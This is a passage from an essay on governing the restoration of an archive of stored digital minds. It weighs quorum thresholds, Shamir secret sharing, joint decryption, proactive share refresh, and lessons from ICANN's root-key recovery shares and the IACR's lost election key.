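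The table also allows a rough version of their calculation, weighing permanent deadlock against capture. If each holder has a 10% chance of being lost and a 10% chance of being controlled by a faction, moving from 5-of-9 to 6-of-9 raises the chance of deadlock by 0.74 percentage points and lowers the chance of capture by 0.083 points. The move is worthwhile only if capture is more than nine times as bad as deadlock. Moving to 7-of-9 raises the chance of deadlock by another 4.5 points and lowers the chance of capture by only 0.006 points, so capture would have to be more than 729 times as bad.

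A ratio that high is hard to defend. Permanent deadlock means that everyone in the archive is dead for good. Capture might mean that a regime wakes its friends and leaves everyone else in storage, where a later government could still rescue them. It might also mean that somebody wakes a million people to exploit them, which could well be worse than death, but 729 times worse for everyone involved is a strong claim. On these figures, 5-of-9 or 6-of-9 looks about right, and a higher threshold needs further justification, such as a belief that factions are much more likely than disasters. If each holder has only an even chance of surviving, capture has to be about 300 times as bad as deadlock to justify even the move from five to six.

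### Preventing two conflicting orders

The 3-of-9 rule does best at surviving a disaster, but it allows three separate quorums to claim the same machines for three different lists of people. To prevent this, any two quorums must share at least one holder, who can refuse to approve the second order.

Two quorums of k holders fill 2k places from a pool of only n holders, so at least 2k − n holders must belong to both. For 5-of-9, that is one holder. For 4-of-9, the result is negative, so the two quorums may not overlap. Guaranteeing an overlap therefore requires a threshold of more than half of n. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) defines a quorum system as one in which any two quorums overlap. Computer scientists use such systems to stop two groups of machines from making incompatible changes to the same data.

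Overlap isn't necessary for every decision. Rae gives the example of the United States Supreme Court, which agrees to hear a case if four of its nine justices want to. Two different groups of four can each choose a case without conflict, because the court can hear both. The holders could use a similar rule to order an inspection of the disks, since two inspections do no harm. They couldn't safely use it to allocate scarce hardware, or to decide which of two copies of the same person should run.

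A shared holder is useful only if it is honest. Under 5-of-9, two quorums may have only a single member in common, and if that holder approves both orders, the protection is gone. If as many as f holders may be dishonest, the overlap has to be larger than f, so that it always includes somebody honest:

2k − n > f

With nine holders, any two groups of six share at least three members, so a 6-of-9 rule tolerates two dishonest holders. A 7-of-9 rule raises the minimum overlap to five and tolerates four. The honest holders also have to remember what they have already approved, so each needs a record that survives a change of staff.

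Dishonest holders can do damage by staying silent as well. If f of them refuse to answer, the remaining n − f must still be able to form a quorum, so k can be at most n − f. Putting the two conditions together gives

2(n − f) − n > f, and therefore n > 3f

An authority therefore needs at least 3f + 1 holders to cope with f holders who may lie or stay silent. Seven holders are enough to cope with two such holders. Nine can still cope with only two, with a threshold of six or seven, but ten can cope with three, with a threshold of seven.

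This is a reason to choose 6-of-9 over 5-of-9 that the earlier calculation left out, because it counted only the case in which a faction controls an entire quorum. Under 5-of-9, one corrupt holder could approve an order with four honest holders and a conflicting order with the other four, if neither group knew about the other. This is most likely when holders can't all reach each other, as may happen in a catastrophe.

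### When most holders will probably die

Requiring any two quorums to overlap limits what any threshold can achieve. Suppose that members fail independently and with equal probability. If each member is more likely to survive than to fail, a simple majority has the best chance of being able to act. If each is more likely to fail, the best rule gives all the power to one member. *The Load, Capacity, and Availability of Quorum Systems* credits the first result to *The Reliability of Voting Mechanisms* (Barbara and Garcia-Molina, 1987), which studied how to assign votes among unreliable computers so that some group could usually act. It credits the second to *The Availability of Quorum Systems* (Peleg and Wool, 1995). Peleg and Wool called the two systems "democracy" and "monarchy", as the engineer Brooker (2021) notes.

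*Optimal availability quorum systems* (Amir and Wool, 1998) sets out conditions that help explain why the best overlapping rule depends on whether each holder is more likely to live or die. If the nine holders are split into any two groups, an overlapping rule can't allow both groups to act, because they have no member in common. The rule can therefore work in at most one of two disasters, the one where only the first group survives or the one where only the second does, and it should work in the more likely one. When each holder is more likely to live than die, the more likely disaster is always the one with more survivors, and a simple majority works in every one of those. When each holder is more likely to die, the more likely disaster is the one with fewer survivors. No overlapping rule can work in all of those, because two small groups of survivors may have no member in common, and the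 best remaining option is to rely on a single named holder.

If each holder has a 90% chance of surviving, a single holder survives 90% of the time, a 2-of-3 quorum 97.2% and a 5-of-9 quorum 99.9%. If each has a 30% chance, the order reverses, with 30% for the single holder, 21.6% for the 2-of-3 quorum and 9.9% for the 5-of-9 quorum. Adding holders makes a majority rule less likely to work when each holder is more likely to die than survive. A 3-of-9 rule would still work 53.7% of the time, but only because it doesn't require any two quorums to share a holder.

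The theorem doesn't show that an authority expecting a terrible catastrophe should hand the archive to one institution, because it concerns only whether somebody can act, not whether they act well. At a 10% chance of capture per holder, a faction is over a hundred times as likely to control a single named holder as to control five of nine. The sole holder would also have all the weaknesses of a lone steward. The theorem also compares only fixed rules, so it doesn't cover a rule that begins at 5-of-9 and drops to a lower threshold after a long silence, which the section on deadlock discusses.

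The founders should pay more attention to how likely each holder is to survive than to how many holders there are. If four of the nine institutions are in cities that would be targets in a war, replacing them with institutions in safer places does more good than adding six more like them. Raising every holder's chance of survival from 30% to 50% increases the chance that at least five of the nine survive from 9.9% to 50%. Under a majority rule, changing the number of holders could not achieve this.

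Real holders will differ in reliability, and Amir and Wool extend the theorem to cover this. A holder more likely to fail than survive should get no vote, unless every holder is that unreliable, in which case the least unreliable one should decide alone. The best weight for each reliable holder is log₂((1 − p)/p), where p is its probability of failing, with a separate procedure for breaking ties. A holder with a 10% chance of failing gets a weight of 3.17 and one with a 30% chance gets 1.22, so the safer holder's vote counts about two and a half times as much.

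Unequal weights have a drawback for an archive, since they make the most reliable institution the most valuable one to corrupt. They also require good estimates of p. Amir and Wool tried their method on 14 computers they had monitored for six months, and even then they adjusted the figures, because a computer that had never failed would otherwise get infinite weight and determine every decision alone. A national library that has lasted three centuries has a similarly flawless record, but that record is weak evidence of how it would fare in a catastrophe that destroyed most of the world's digital minds, because it has never been through one.

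Yu (2006), in *Signed quorum systems*, points out that even the best ordinary system needs more than half its servers to be working, and proposes one that can operate when only a small, fixed number survive. Any such system has to weaken the guarantee that quorums overlap, because strict overlap requires a working majority. A small risk of inconsistency may be acceptable to keep a website running, but it is harder to accept when an inconsistency means two copies of one person, each with a claim to the same name, house and children.

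### Whether nine holders are enough

Organisations that split keys often seem to choose the number of holders, and how many must agree, by habit. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, splits a recovery key among seven people, any four of whom can use it to unlock a backup of the system's master key. In ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Steve Crocker, a former chair of its board, challenged those numbers, saying "Everybody likes the number seven." He thought the designers should derive the numbers from the probability that enough members collude and the probability that too many are absent.

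Crocker suggested example targets of a chance of collusion below one in a million or one in a billion, and a chance of too many absences below one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Some years earlier, he had done a rough calculation for a simple k-of-n system. He found that the numbers in use "didn't match at all" and that the protection people might want would require "enormously bigger" ones. He did not give his assumptions or his answer.

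The binomial formula gives an idea of what he may have meant. If each of ICANN's seven members has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being absent, the chance that at least four collude is 0.27%, or about one in 370, and the chance that at least four are absent is the same. Both are too high for even the looser targets. Meeting those targets requires at least 16 members with a threshold of ten, and meeting the stricter pair requires at least 24 members with a threshold of 15.

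Those groups have more than seven members, though perhaps not vastly more. The required size grows much faster if members are less reliable. If each member has a 30% chance of being absent, a simple majority rule needs 55 members to bring the chance of deadlock below one in 1,000. If each has a 50% chance of being absent, no group is large enough, because a majority of any odd-sized group will be present exactly half the time.

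Kim Davies, who leads the ICANN team responsible for the key, agreed that Crocker had raised good points but didn't want to suggest that the system was broken, since it was still working quite well. He added that his team had once proposed a change to increase redundancy, but the trusted community members who hold the credentials had rejected it. A restoration authority could meet the same resistance, since each new holder reduces the existing holders' influence.

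Crocker also noted that ICANN had over a decade of data on absences but nothing from which to estimate the chance of collusion. This seriously limits any attempt to calculate the right threshold. A restoration authority could estimate how often institutions miss meetings or lose documents, but its figures for corruption and for survival in a disaster that has never happened would be close to guesses. A target of one in a billion is falsely precise if the 10% it assumes might really be 30%. At 30%, the chance that a faction controls five of nine holders is 9.9% instead of 0.09%.

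Larger groups take longer to agree, and each extra institution is another place from which a key share could leak. It may also be hard to find 24 institutions that are competent and likely to outlast a catastrophe, yet not under the influence of the same few governments. Adding a dozen that all depend on one government would improve the calculated odds without making the archive safer. Nine well-chosen holders are probably a reasonable start for an authority that can't find more, as long as nobody assumes they provide one-in-a-million protection.

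### Thresholds for the seven decisions

The table below applies these results to the decisions listed earlier, assuming that at most two members of each group lie or stay silent. An authority with better information about its holders might choose differently.

| Decision | Votes needed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying that the catastrophe happened and is over | 5 of 7 investigators | Seven members are the fewest that can cope with two bad ones, and five is then the only threshold that works |
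| Restoring anyone at all | 6 of 9 holders | Two dishonest holders can't help to approve conflicting orders |
| Fixing the order | 6 of 9 holders | Two rival queues for the same machines would be unworkable, and lots are available if the vote fails |
| Approving conditions and hardware | 5 of 7 guardians and representatives of surviving digital minds | Either group can object, but two bad members can't block every site |
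| Pausing further restorations | 1 of 9 holders to start, 3 to renew | A short delay does little harm, and three votes must include an honest one |
| Changing the rules | 7 of 9 holders | This is the highest threshold that two silent holders can't block |
| Destroying backups | No number of votes | Only the depositor's own order is enough |

Under a 6-of-9 rule, any two groups that can order a restoration must share some holders, but one holder could call for a pause while six others approve a restoration. The rules therefore have to state that the pause wins. Any four holders can already stop a restoration by withholding their votes, so a separate power to pause is useful only if it takes three holders or fewer. Each holder should get only one pause without support from others, so that two bad holders can't take turns pausing the process forever.

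The threshold for changing the rules must be at least as high as any threshold it can change. If five holders could rewrite the rules, they could lower the requirement for restoration from six to five and then restore whomever they liked. Barberà and Jackson, as reviewed by Schmitz and Tröger, call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative could win enough votes to replace it. An authority whose rule is not self-stable may spend its first months after a catastrophe arguing about procedure while the disks decay.

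A high threshold for changing the rules also makes them hard to relax in an emergency. If each of nine holders has an even chance of surviving, there is a 25.4% chance that the six needed to approve a restoration will remain, and only a 9.0% chance that the seven needed to change the rules will. In most disasters where the survivors need an easier rule, too few will be left to adopt one, so the founders have to include one in the original rules.

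## Splitting the archive key among the holders

A rule that six of nine holders must approve a restoration does not physically prevent one holder from acting alone. If one of the nine institutions runs the data centre and has the only key to the archive, it could lose a vote eight to one and still restore its own citizens the same day. The other eight could sue, but the minds would already be awake, and after a catastrophe there may be no working court.

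If the founders split the key, no institution can read a backup until enough others contribute their shares. The founders can also spread the archive more widely, because even an institution that nobody would trust with a vote can safely store encrypted data.

A split key enforces only the decisions that involve reading a backup, so several of the thresholds proposed earlier still depend on law or custom. If one holder calls a pause, six others can still combine their shares. Anyone with access to the disks can wipe them without a key. Six holders who rebuild the key can split it again under any threshold, even though changing the rules is supposed to take seven votes.

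### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

The standard method comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which opens with a puzzle. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. If they use padlocks, every group of five needs a separate lock that no one in the group can open. That makes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. The 6-of-9 archive would need 126 locks and 56 keys per institution.

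Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k determine a polynomial with k coefficients. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, makes the secret the constant term of a polynomial and picks the other coefficients at random. Each holder receives one point on the curve.

Take a 3-of-5 scheme in which the secret is 11 and the random coefficients are 5 and 3:

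f(x) = 11 + 5x + 3x²

The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping only the remainder. At x = 1 the polynomial gives 19, so the first share is 2.

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) in ordinary arithmetic | 19 | 33 | 53 | 79 | 111 |
| Share (remainder after dividing by 17) | 2 | 16 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

Holder 4's share happens to equal the secret, but holder 4 has no way of knowing that.

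To recover the secret, three holders work out the curve's value at x = 0, where every term except the secret disappears. Interpolation gives this value as a weighted sum of their shares, and the weights depend only on which holders take part. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are:

- Holder 1: (0 − 2)(0 − 3) / (1 − 2)(1 − 3) = 3
- Holder 2: (0 − 1)(0 − 3) / (2 − 1)(2 − 3) = −3
- Holder 3: (0 − 1)(0 − 2) / (3 − 1)(3 − 2) = 1

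The sum is 3 × 2 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 2 = −40, and adding 17 three times gives 11. Holders 2, 4 and 5 would get the same answer using weights of 9, 12 and 14.

If only holders 1 and 2 cooperate, they can calculate 3 × 2 − 3 × 16 = −42, which is 9 modulo 17. The secret is therefore 9 plus holder 3's share, modulo 17. That share could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret. Because the dealer chose the coefficients at random, all 17 possible secrets fit the two holders' shares equally well, so the two holders learn nothing about the secret.

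This result depends on the remainders. If the dealer had used ordinary arithmetic with whole-number coefficients of zero or more, the first two shares would have been 19 and 33, and only five secrets would fit them: 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13.

A real key is a number with dozens of digits, and the prime that replaces 17 has to be larger than the key. Someone with too few shares couldn't work out the key from them, even with unlimited computing power. But this guarantee covers only the key, and someone who has copied the encrypted archive might one day break the encryption itself. That is a serious concern for an archive meant to last for decades.

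The scheme can also give holders unequal power. Shamir suggests giving a company's president three points and each vice-president two. An authority that weights votes by reliability, as discussed earlier, could give five points to a holder with a 10% chance of failing and two to a holder with a 30% chance.

### Lost shares and betrayed shares

G. R. Blakley, who developed a different threshold scheme at about the same time, classified the ways a key's guardians can fail. A guardian may lose its share or betray it to someone unauthorized. Losses can cause deadlock and betrayals can cause capture, though a 6-of-9 archive can withstand three losses or five betrayals. If each institution keeps a spare copy of its share, losses become less likely but betrayals more likely.

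A thief who takes the only copy of a share causes both failures at once. Four such thefts would leave the holders with five shares, too few to open the archive. The thief could not open it either, but could demand a ransom for returning the shares.

A holder can also lie about its share. Suppose holder 3 in the small example waits until the first two have revealed theirs. It uses its real share, 2, to work out that the secret is 11, then submits 5 instead. The others calculate 14, which doesn't open the archive, and only holder 3 has the key. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) describes an error-correcting scheme that gives the right answer despite s false shares, provided that k + 2s holders take part. With a threshold of six, the scheme would need eight holders to withstand one liar and ten to withstand two, but the archive has fewer than ten.

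In a less demanding defence, the dealer publishes a check value for each share. Others can use this value to test the share but not to work it out. This would expose holder 3's lie, but holder 3 would still have the key.

### Giving each nation its own threshold

Under a plain 6-of-9 rule, any six shares can open the archive. If the nine institutions belong to three rival blocs of three, two blocs can open it against the wishes of the third.

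Simmons proposed compartmented schemes for situations like this. In his example, a treaty requires the Americans and the Soviets to agree before some action, and each country wants at least two of its own controllers to approve. The action must be impossible even if every American controller and one Soviet controller agree. No simple threshold can guarantee this, because a large enough American team could reach the threshold alone.

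One way to build such a scheme is to split the secret twice. Using the same small numbers, the dealer splits the secret, 11, into three parts, 4, 10 and 14, which add up to 28, or 11 modulo 17. Each bloc gets one part and splits it among its three institutions so that any two can recover it. The first bloc might use the line 4 + 3x, which gives shares of 7, 10 and 13. If two whole blocs conspire with one institution from the third, they cannot recover the third part, which could still be any number from 0 to 16.

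Simmons also describes a version in which any two of three parties are enough. The table compares both versions with the plain rule, assuming as before that each institution has a 90% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of falling under a faction's control. In the last column, the faction already controls all three institutions in one bloc.

| Rule | Fewest institutions needed | Quorum survives | Faction controls a quorum | Faction controls a quorum if it starts with one bloc |
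|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine | 6 | 99.2% | 0.006% | 1.6% |
| Two of three institutions in any two blocs | 4 | 99.8% | 0.23% | 5.5% |
| Two of three institutions in every bloc | 6 | 91.8% | 0.002% | 0.08% |

Requiring every bloc to take part gives the best protection against a government that controls its own institutions, but it also gives each bloc a veto. If a war destroyed all three institutions in one bloc, nobody could ever open the archive. Under the same conditions, the plain rule would still work 53% of the time and the two-bloc rule 94%. The every-bloc rule makes sense for a weapons treaty, where doing nothing is usually safe, but it makes sense for an archive only if the blocs would rather lose everyone in it than let their rivals open it without them.

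Compartments can also be groups other than nations. For example, the investigators who certify that a catastrophe is over could hold one part of the key, under their 5-of-7 rule, and the nine institutions could hold the other. The institutions then could not open the archive before certification, even if all nine agreed. If each investigator also has a 90% chance of surviving, adding their panel raises the chance of deadlock from 0.8% to 3.4%.

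### One approval can release everything

When six holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on one machine, and anyone with access to that machine can copy it. If one key protects the entire archive, a vote to restore a single family may permanently let somebody read every backup.

Shamir imagined a device that rebuilds a company's key, signs its cheques, and then destroys the key. An archive could use a similar device, but its holders would have to trust it to erase the key. The company could replace its key if it leaked. Replacing the archive's key would not protect encrypted data that someone had already copied, because the old key would still decrypt that copy.

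The basic scheme doesn't reveal when a quorum has met, so six holders could rebuild the key in secret. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues look for ways to detect and punish holders who collude. Their approach assumes that some computing tasks are easy for a single machine but impractical to divide among machines whose owners distrust each other. Even if that assumption holds, punishment may not deter a faction that expects to be in power once the minds are restored.

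The simplest way to limit the damage is to give each mind, or each batch of minds, its own key. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* describes a hypothetical missile battery whose commander wants to release one launch code to the officers without weakening control over the other codes. Simmons rejects a separate sharing scheme for each code because officers could not memorise so many secrets. Institutions can store their shares instead. If each share takes 32 bytes, each holder's shares for a million minds fill 32 megabytes.

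Each key should cover only the backups that the holders decide on together. If they draw lots by household, each household could have its own key, so that approving one household doesn't expose anyone else's backups. The main drawback is the administrative work, because every new backup requires a delivery to all nine holders. If a million depositors each made one backup a year, that would mean nine million deliveries annually.

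**Joint decryption.** The holders can also open a backup without rebuilding the key. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes how election systems do this with trustees who each hold part of the key that decrypts the votes. In an archive, each backup would have its own small key, which the depositor's software would encrypt with a public key that anyone may use, so the depositor would not need to contact the holders.

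Each lock includes a different published number, c, and opening it requires c raised to the power of the archive's secret. In the small example that is c¹¹. The holders can calculate it from the shares they already have, in a number system where powers of c repeat every 17 steps. Holder 1 calculates c² on its own machine, holder 2 calculates c¹⁶, and holder 3 calculates c². Anyone can then combine the results using the weights from before:

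(c²)³ × (c¹⁶)⁻³ × (c²)¹ = c⁻⁴⁰ = c¹¹

This opens only one backup, because every other lock has a different c. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out a holder's share from its result, at least with today's computers. The election systems use ElGamal encryption, which a large quantum computer could break, so a long-lived archive would need a replacement for it.

The dealer, who creates and hands out the shares, is another weak point because a dishonest one could keep the key. Jackson, Martin and O'Keefe (1997) point out in *Mutually Trusted Authority-Free Secret Sharing Schemes* that traditional schemes depend on everyone trusting an authority to fill this role. The holders can do without a dealer if each picks its own secret number and splits it among all nine. The archive's secret is the sum of the nine numbers, and each holder adds up the pieces it received to get its share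 of that secret.

Each holder also publishes a value derived from its secret number, and these values combine into the archive's public key. A holder that publishes last can choose a value that cancels out the others, leaving a public key whose secret key it already knows. The holders can catch this by checking their shares, but only if enough of them are honest. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published election protocol overlooked this problem. Without further safeguards, four dishonest holders could carry out this attack on a 6-of-9 archive, although a quorum is six. The usual defence is to make each holder prove that it knows the secret number behind its value.

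Benaloh and colleagues also report that real election trustees rarely have the expertise their role assumes. They tend to press the buttons they are told to press, on devices and software from a single supplier. That equipment could leak every share while showing the trustees what they expect to see. A national library could do better by hiring its own engineers. Researchers have studied the people less than the mathematics. *Mind the Gap* (2020) found no complete security analysis of threshold schemes that included what the participants do and decide.

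A tamper-resistant device could hold the whole key and decrypt only what the holders have approved. Estonia's internet voting system long relied on a single key in such a device. As Benaloh and colleagues explain, anyone who extracts the key or tricks the device can read the votes, and if the device fails, nobody can count them. Backups reduce the risk of losing the key but give thieves more copies to steal. It seems better to give each of the nine holders a device that protects their own share, so that a faulty device affects only one share.

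Joint decryption, with a small key for each mind, limits the damage from a bad approval more effectively than rebuilding a master key, but it is complex. Benaloh and colleagues note that even an expert may be uneasy about reviewing the code for a full threshold scheme during a key ceremony, and the survivors of a catastrophe might have to get that code running decades after the people who wrote it died. Shamir's original scheme is simple enough for survivors to rebuild from a printed page. The holders could use joint decryption for ordinary restorations and keep printed shares of the master key as a last resort, but the printed shares would bring back the risk that a single meeting of holders releases every mind in the archive.

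### Running a mind that nobody can copy

All of these methods end with a readable mind on somebody's computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy it. AI developers have a similar problem with their models' weights. Researchers who study shared control of AI models are looking for ways to let several parties run a model together without any of them possessing it.

In model splitting, each party keeps some of the weights, so the parties must cooperate to run the model. The protection is weaker than in Shamir's secret sharing because a slice of a model, unlike a share of a key, contains part of the original. Someone with most of the weights might be able to retrain the rest. Rebuilding a person this way could produce a damaged mind that suffers, so splitting the mind looks like a bad substitute for splitting a key.

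Secure multi-party computation keeps the weights and everything calculated from them divided among the holders throughout the computation. No holder sees the mind, so none can copy it alone, but their machines must exchange messages constantly, which makes the computation much slower. A restored person would also stop running if too many holders withdrew.

Trusted hardware decrypts the model only inside a protected part of a chip. The chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running, which the holders could check before releasing a mind to it. This is probably the most practical of the three options for a mind that has to run at a useful speed. But everyone would depend on the chip's manufacturer, and one hidden flaw could expose every mind running on that design.

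This work is still closer to a research agenda than a set of finished tools. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024; updated 2025) lists both shared model governance and tamper-resistant hardware as unsolved problems. It describes many of the tools it covers as hypothetical and does not claim that they can be built. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) recommends protected chips to prevent weight theft, along with attestation and a limit of one running instance to prevent covert large-scale use. A one-instance limit would suit an archive because it could stop a host from running a second copy of the same person. But Gomes presents these measures as parts of a policy proposal, and still has to address older chips that lack the necessary features, the difficulty of large-scale attestation, and the threat to civil liberties.

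### What a key can't settle

Six valid shares show only that six holders cooperated or that somebody else obtained their shares. The restoration may still be unjustified, because someone may have deceived all six holders into approving it.

Encryption also doesn't prove that a backup is authentic. If anyone may encrypt a backup with the archive's public key, a forger can deposit a fake one. Depositors can sign their backups, and the holders can keep a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal later changes. But if an attacker had altered Shriya's mind in February, her March backup would still carry a valid signature and a matching fingerprint. The holders would have to decrypt the backup to examine it, and they would have to wake her to ask whether she felt like herself.

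The holders also need computers. An owner who rents them out can set conditions, favour some minds over others, or switch off the power, and attestation doesn't prevent this. If only one company has enough working machines after a catastrophe, every restoration will need its consent, no matter how the nine institutions vote.

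## Avoiding deadlock when key holders die

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society, could not decrypt the result of its own election. Its members had spent a month voting to fill seven posts through Helios, an online system that encrypts every ballot. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts, so that no two trustees could conspire to read votes or settle the outcome. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, and nobody could recover the result, according to the association's notice to members, which Gutmann (2025) reposted to a mailing list.

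As heise online reported in *WTF*, Yung resigned as a trustee and the association restarted the vote, promising a clear procedure for looking after keys and requiring only two of the three key parts. The new rule prevents a repeat of the deadlock, but it no longer protects against two colluding trustees. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) proposed five trustees with a threshold of three, which would have kept that protection. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 14% of the time, a 2-of-3 rule 0.7%, and a 3-of-5 rule about 0.1%.

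The society could recover because its voters were still there to vote again. Nobody can ask a million stored minds to make new backups.

### The search for one share of a root key

ICANN's recovery shares for the root key are the most complete precedent for what happens when a key holder dies. The root key signs the top level of the internet's address book, which lets computers check that an address they look up is genuine. ICANN keeps working copies of the key in four tamper-resistant devices, two in each of two buildings on opposite sides of the United States. Each building has seven officers with credentials for its devices, and three of them must be present to switch a device on. The officers use their credentials at signing ceremonies roughly every three months.

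Each building also stores an encrypted backup of the devices' contents in case the devices fail. The seven recovery key shareholders are not among these officers and don't have the backup.

One of the seven was Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who died in April 2021. His discoveries had helped make the case for signing the root. He attended the first ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, in 2010 and took his share away in a sealed bag. He confirmed once a year that the share was safe, but he never had to bring it back because nobody needed the backup.

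At the ICANN workshop in October of that year, Kim Davies described the search that followed. His team waited a few weeks, then realised it had no contact details for the family. The team found relatives through the press interviews they were giving. The relatives referred the team to a lawyer, who had to work out which of the people contacting the family were genuine. Kaminsky's parents knew about his role and were keen to help, but they didn't know where the share was because he had followed his instructions and kept the location secret.

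Kaminsky's share wasn't among his belongings at home. The family and Davies's team concluded that it was probably in a safe deposit box in New York, although he had been living in San Francisco. Settling the estate took many months, and the bank was slow to grant access even after they had identified the branch. The family finally flew to New York just to have the box drilled open. The bag inside was still sealed. Davies met them in San Francisco the next day, took the bag to Los Angeles, and locked it in a safe at ICANN's office. Until a successor took over the share, ICANN held both the backups and one of the shares meant to stop it from opening them alone.

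ICANN didn't strictly need this share. Davies said that any four of the seven were enough, the figure given earlier, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), issued by the team he leads, sets the threshold at five. The policy's change log goes back to 2018 and records no change to that number, so Davies may have misspoken. The six remaining shareholders could have lost two more shares with a threshold of four, but only one with a threshold of five. If each of the seven has a 10% chance of being unavailable, a threshold of five raises the chance of deadlock from the 0.27% calculated earlier to 2.6%.

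The alternative to searching was to issue new shares. Davies said this required all seven shareholders to meet, which pandemic travel restrictions made impractical. In normal times, he might have given up the search after a month or two, recalled the other six and appointed a seventh. Mathematically, any quorum can rebuild a split key and split it again, so full attendance isn't necessary. ICANN's procedure required more shareholders to replace the shares than to use the key. A restoration authority should avoid that, because a disaster that kills one holder may well keep others from travelling.

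Davies also questioned whether the recovery shares were useful. The backups sit in the same buildings as the devices they are meant to replace, and he could think of relatively few disasters that would ruin every device but spare the backups. ICANN could store the backups elsewhere or open a third building, though a third building would give attackers another target. Under IANA's 2025 policy, the backups still go into the same safe as the devices. An archive would have a similar flaw if its key shares were spread over nine countries but all its disks were in one city.

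### A new root key can replace a lost one

Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), a team that loses every device first tries to rebuild the root key from a backup with the key shareholders' help. If the backup is gone or the shareholders can't come, the team makes a new key on camera, signs the root with it, and publishes its public half so that computers can start trusting it. Until someone updates them, some computers might reject genuine addresses, but the internet would recover.

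An archive can't use this second remedy. People can replace a lost signing key by agreeing to trust a new one, but only the original decryption key can open a backup that is already encrypted. If five of the nine institutions lose their shares for good, the other four can't open the old backups, no matter how many new keys they publish.

If the officers who switch on the devices can't attend and there is no time to wait, the procedure also lets the team drill open the safe deposit boxes that hold the officers' credentials, again on film. IANA's policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every officer's smartcard, so no PIN is lost when an officer dies. These shortcuts are sensible for a service that must never stop, but in an archive they would defeat the purpose of splitting the key, since whoever ran the data centre could claim an emergency and drill open the boxes.

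One part of the procedure does suit an archive: the plan for foreseeable long absences, which the team added in April 2020. The officers meet early and sign further ahead than usual, and the team keeps the extra signatures safe until they are due. Holders who use joint decryption could do something similar if war seemed likely. Each would calculate its contribution for a few chosen households in advance and leave it in a sealed envelope with somebody in a safer place. Anyone who stole enough envelopes could wake those households, but not the rest of the archive.

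### Keeping enough shares in use

The table compares five ways to prevent deadlock in the 5-of-9 archive.

| Remedy | What has to survive | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seats tied to offices | The share, and the institution that fills the office | The office stays empty |
| Named successors | The successor, and a way to reach the share | One disaster kills both people |
| A record of where the shares are | The hiding place, and enough people who can read the record | The share itself is gone |
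| Regular reissue | Five holders with working shares | Five holders lose their shares between reissues |
| A fallback to three holders | Three holders, and whatever enforces the waiting period | Only two holders are left |

**Offices and successors.** The Bohemian crown jewels lie behind a door with seven locks in St Vitus Cathedral in Prague. Seven office-holders, including the Czech president, the prime minister, the archbishop and the mayor of Prague, hold one key each, and all seven keys are needed to open the door. If the president dies, the next president gets the key with the job. A locksmith could open the door if a key were lost, but couldn't recover a lost share of an encryption key, so each office that holds a share for an archive needs a spare copy or a way to get a new one.

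Tying seats to offices also works only if the offices are filled, and governments can refuse to fill them, as they have with the World Trade Organization's appeal judges. Naming a successor avoids a dispute over the appointment, but the successor is often a colleague or relative who lives in the same city and could die in the same disaster. When institutions hold the shares, succession can concentrate power. If two of the nine libraries merge, for example, one board ends up with two shares.

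After Davies's talk, Steve Crocker suggested that each shareholder write down where their share is kept and encrypt the note with a second split key, so that several people would have to agree to read it. This needs only software, without any travel, and would have saved months in Kaminsky's case.

It seems better to give the location records to people other than the key holders, such as the investigators who certify that a catastrophe is over, and to encrypt each holder's record separately. The investigators could then look up one dead holder's share without learning where the others are. Giving the second key to the same holders under the same threshold would help only a group that could already open the archive without the missing share. A lower threshold would let a smaller group find all nine hiding places and steal the shares.

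**Reissuing the shares.** Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung, the same Moti Yung who lost his key thirty years later, described proactive secret sharing in 1995. Holders regularly replace their shares without changing the secret. In the small 3-of-5 example from the previous section, where the secret was 11, the holders can refresh their shares by adding a second random curve whose value at x = 0 is zero, such as

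g(x) = 3x + 2x²

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 2 | 16 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| g(x), modulo 17 | 5 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| New share | 7 | 13 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

With the same weights as before, holders 1, 2 and 3 now get 3 × 7 − 3 × 13 + 12 = −6, which is still 11 modulo 17. But a thief who combines holder 1's old share with the new shares of holders 2 and 3 gets 13 instead. In practice, several holders each contribute a random curve, so that none of them knows the total. All holders must also destroy their old shares, since any three old shares still give the secret.

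A quorum can replace a lost share as well. If holder 3 loses its share, holders 1, 2 and 4 can recalculate it from theirs as 13 + (4 − 7)/3 = 12. Real systems hide the intermediate numbers, because three holders who pooled their shares would also learn the secret.

Reissuing lost shares greatly reduces the risk of deadlock when shares disappear gradually. Suppose each of the nine institutions has a 2% chance per year of losing its share. Without replacements, there is a 39% chance that fewer than five shares will be left after 30 years. If the holders replace lost shares every year, a deadlock requires five losses in the same year, and the chance of that over 30 years is about one in 88,000. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but a single war could destroy five shares at once.

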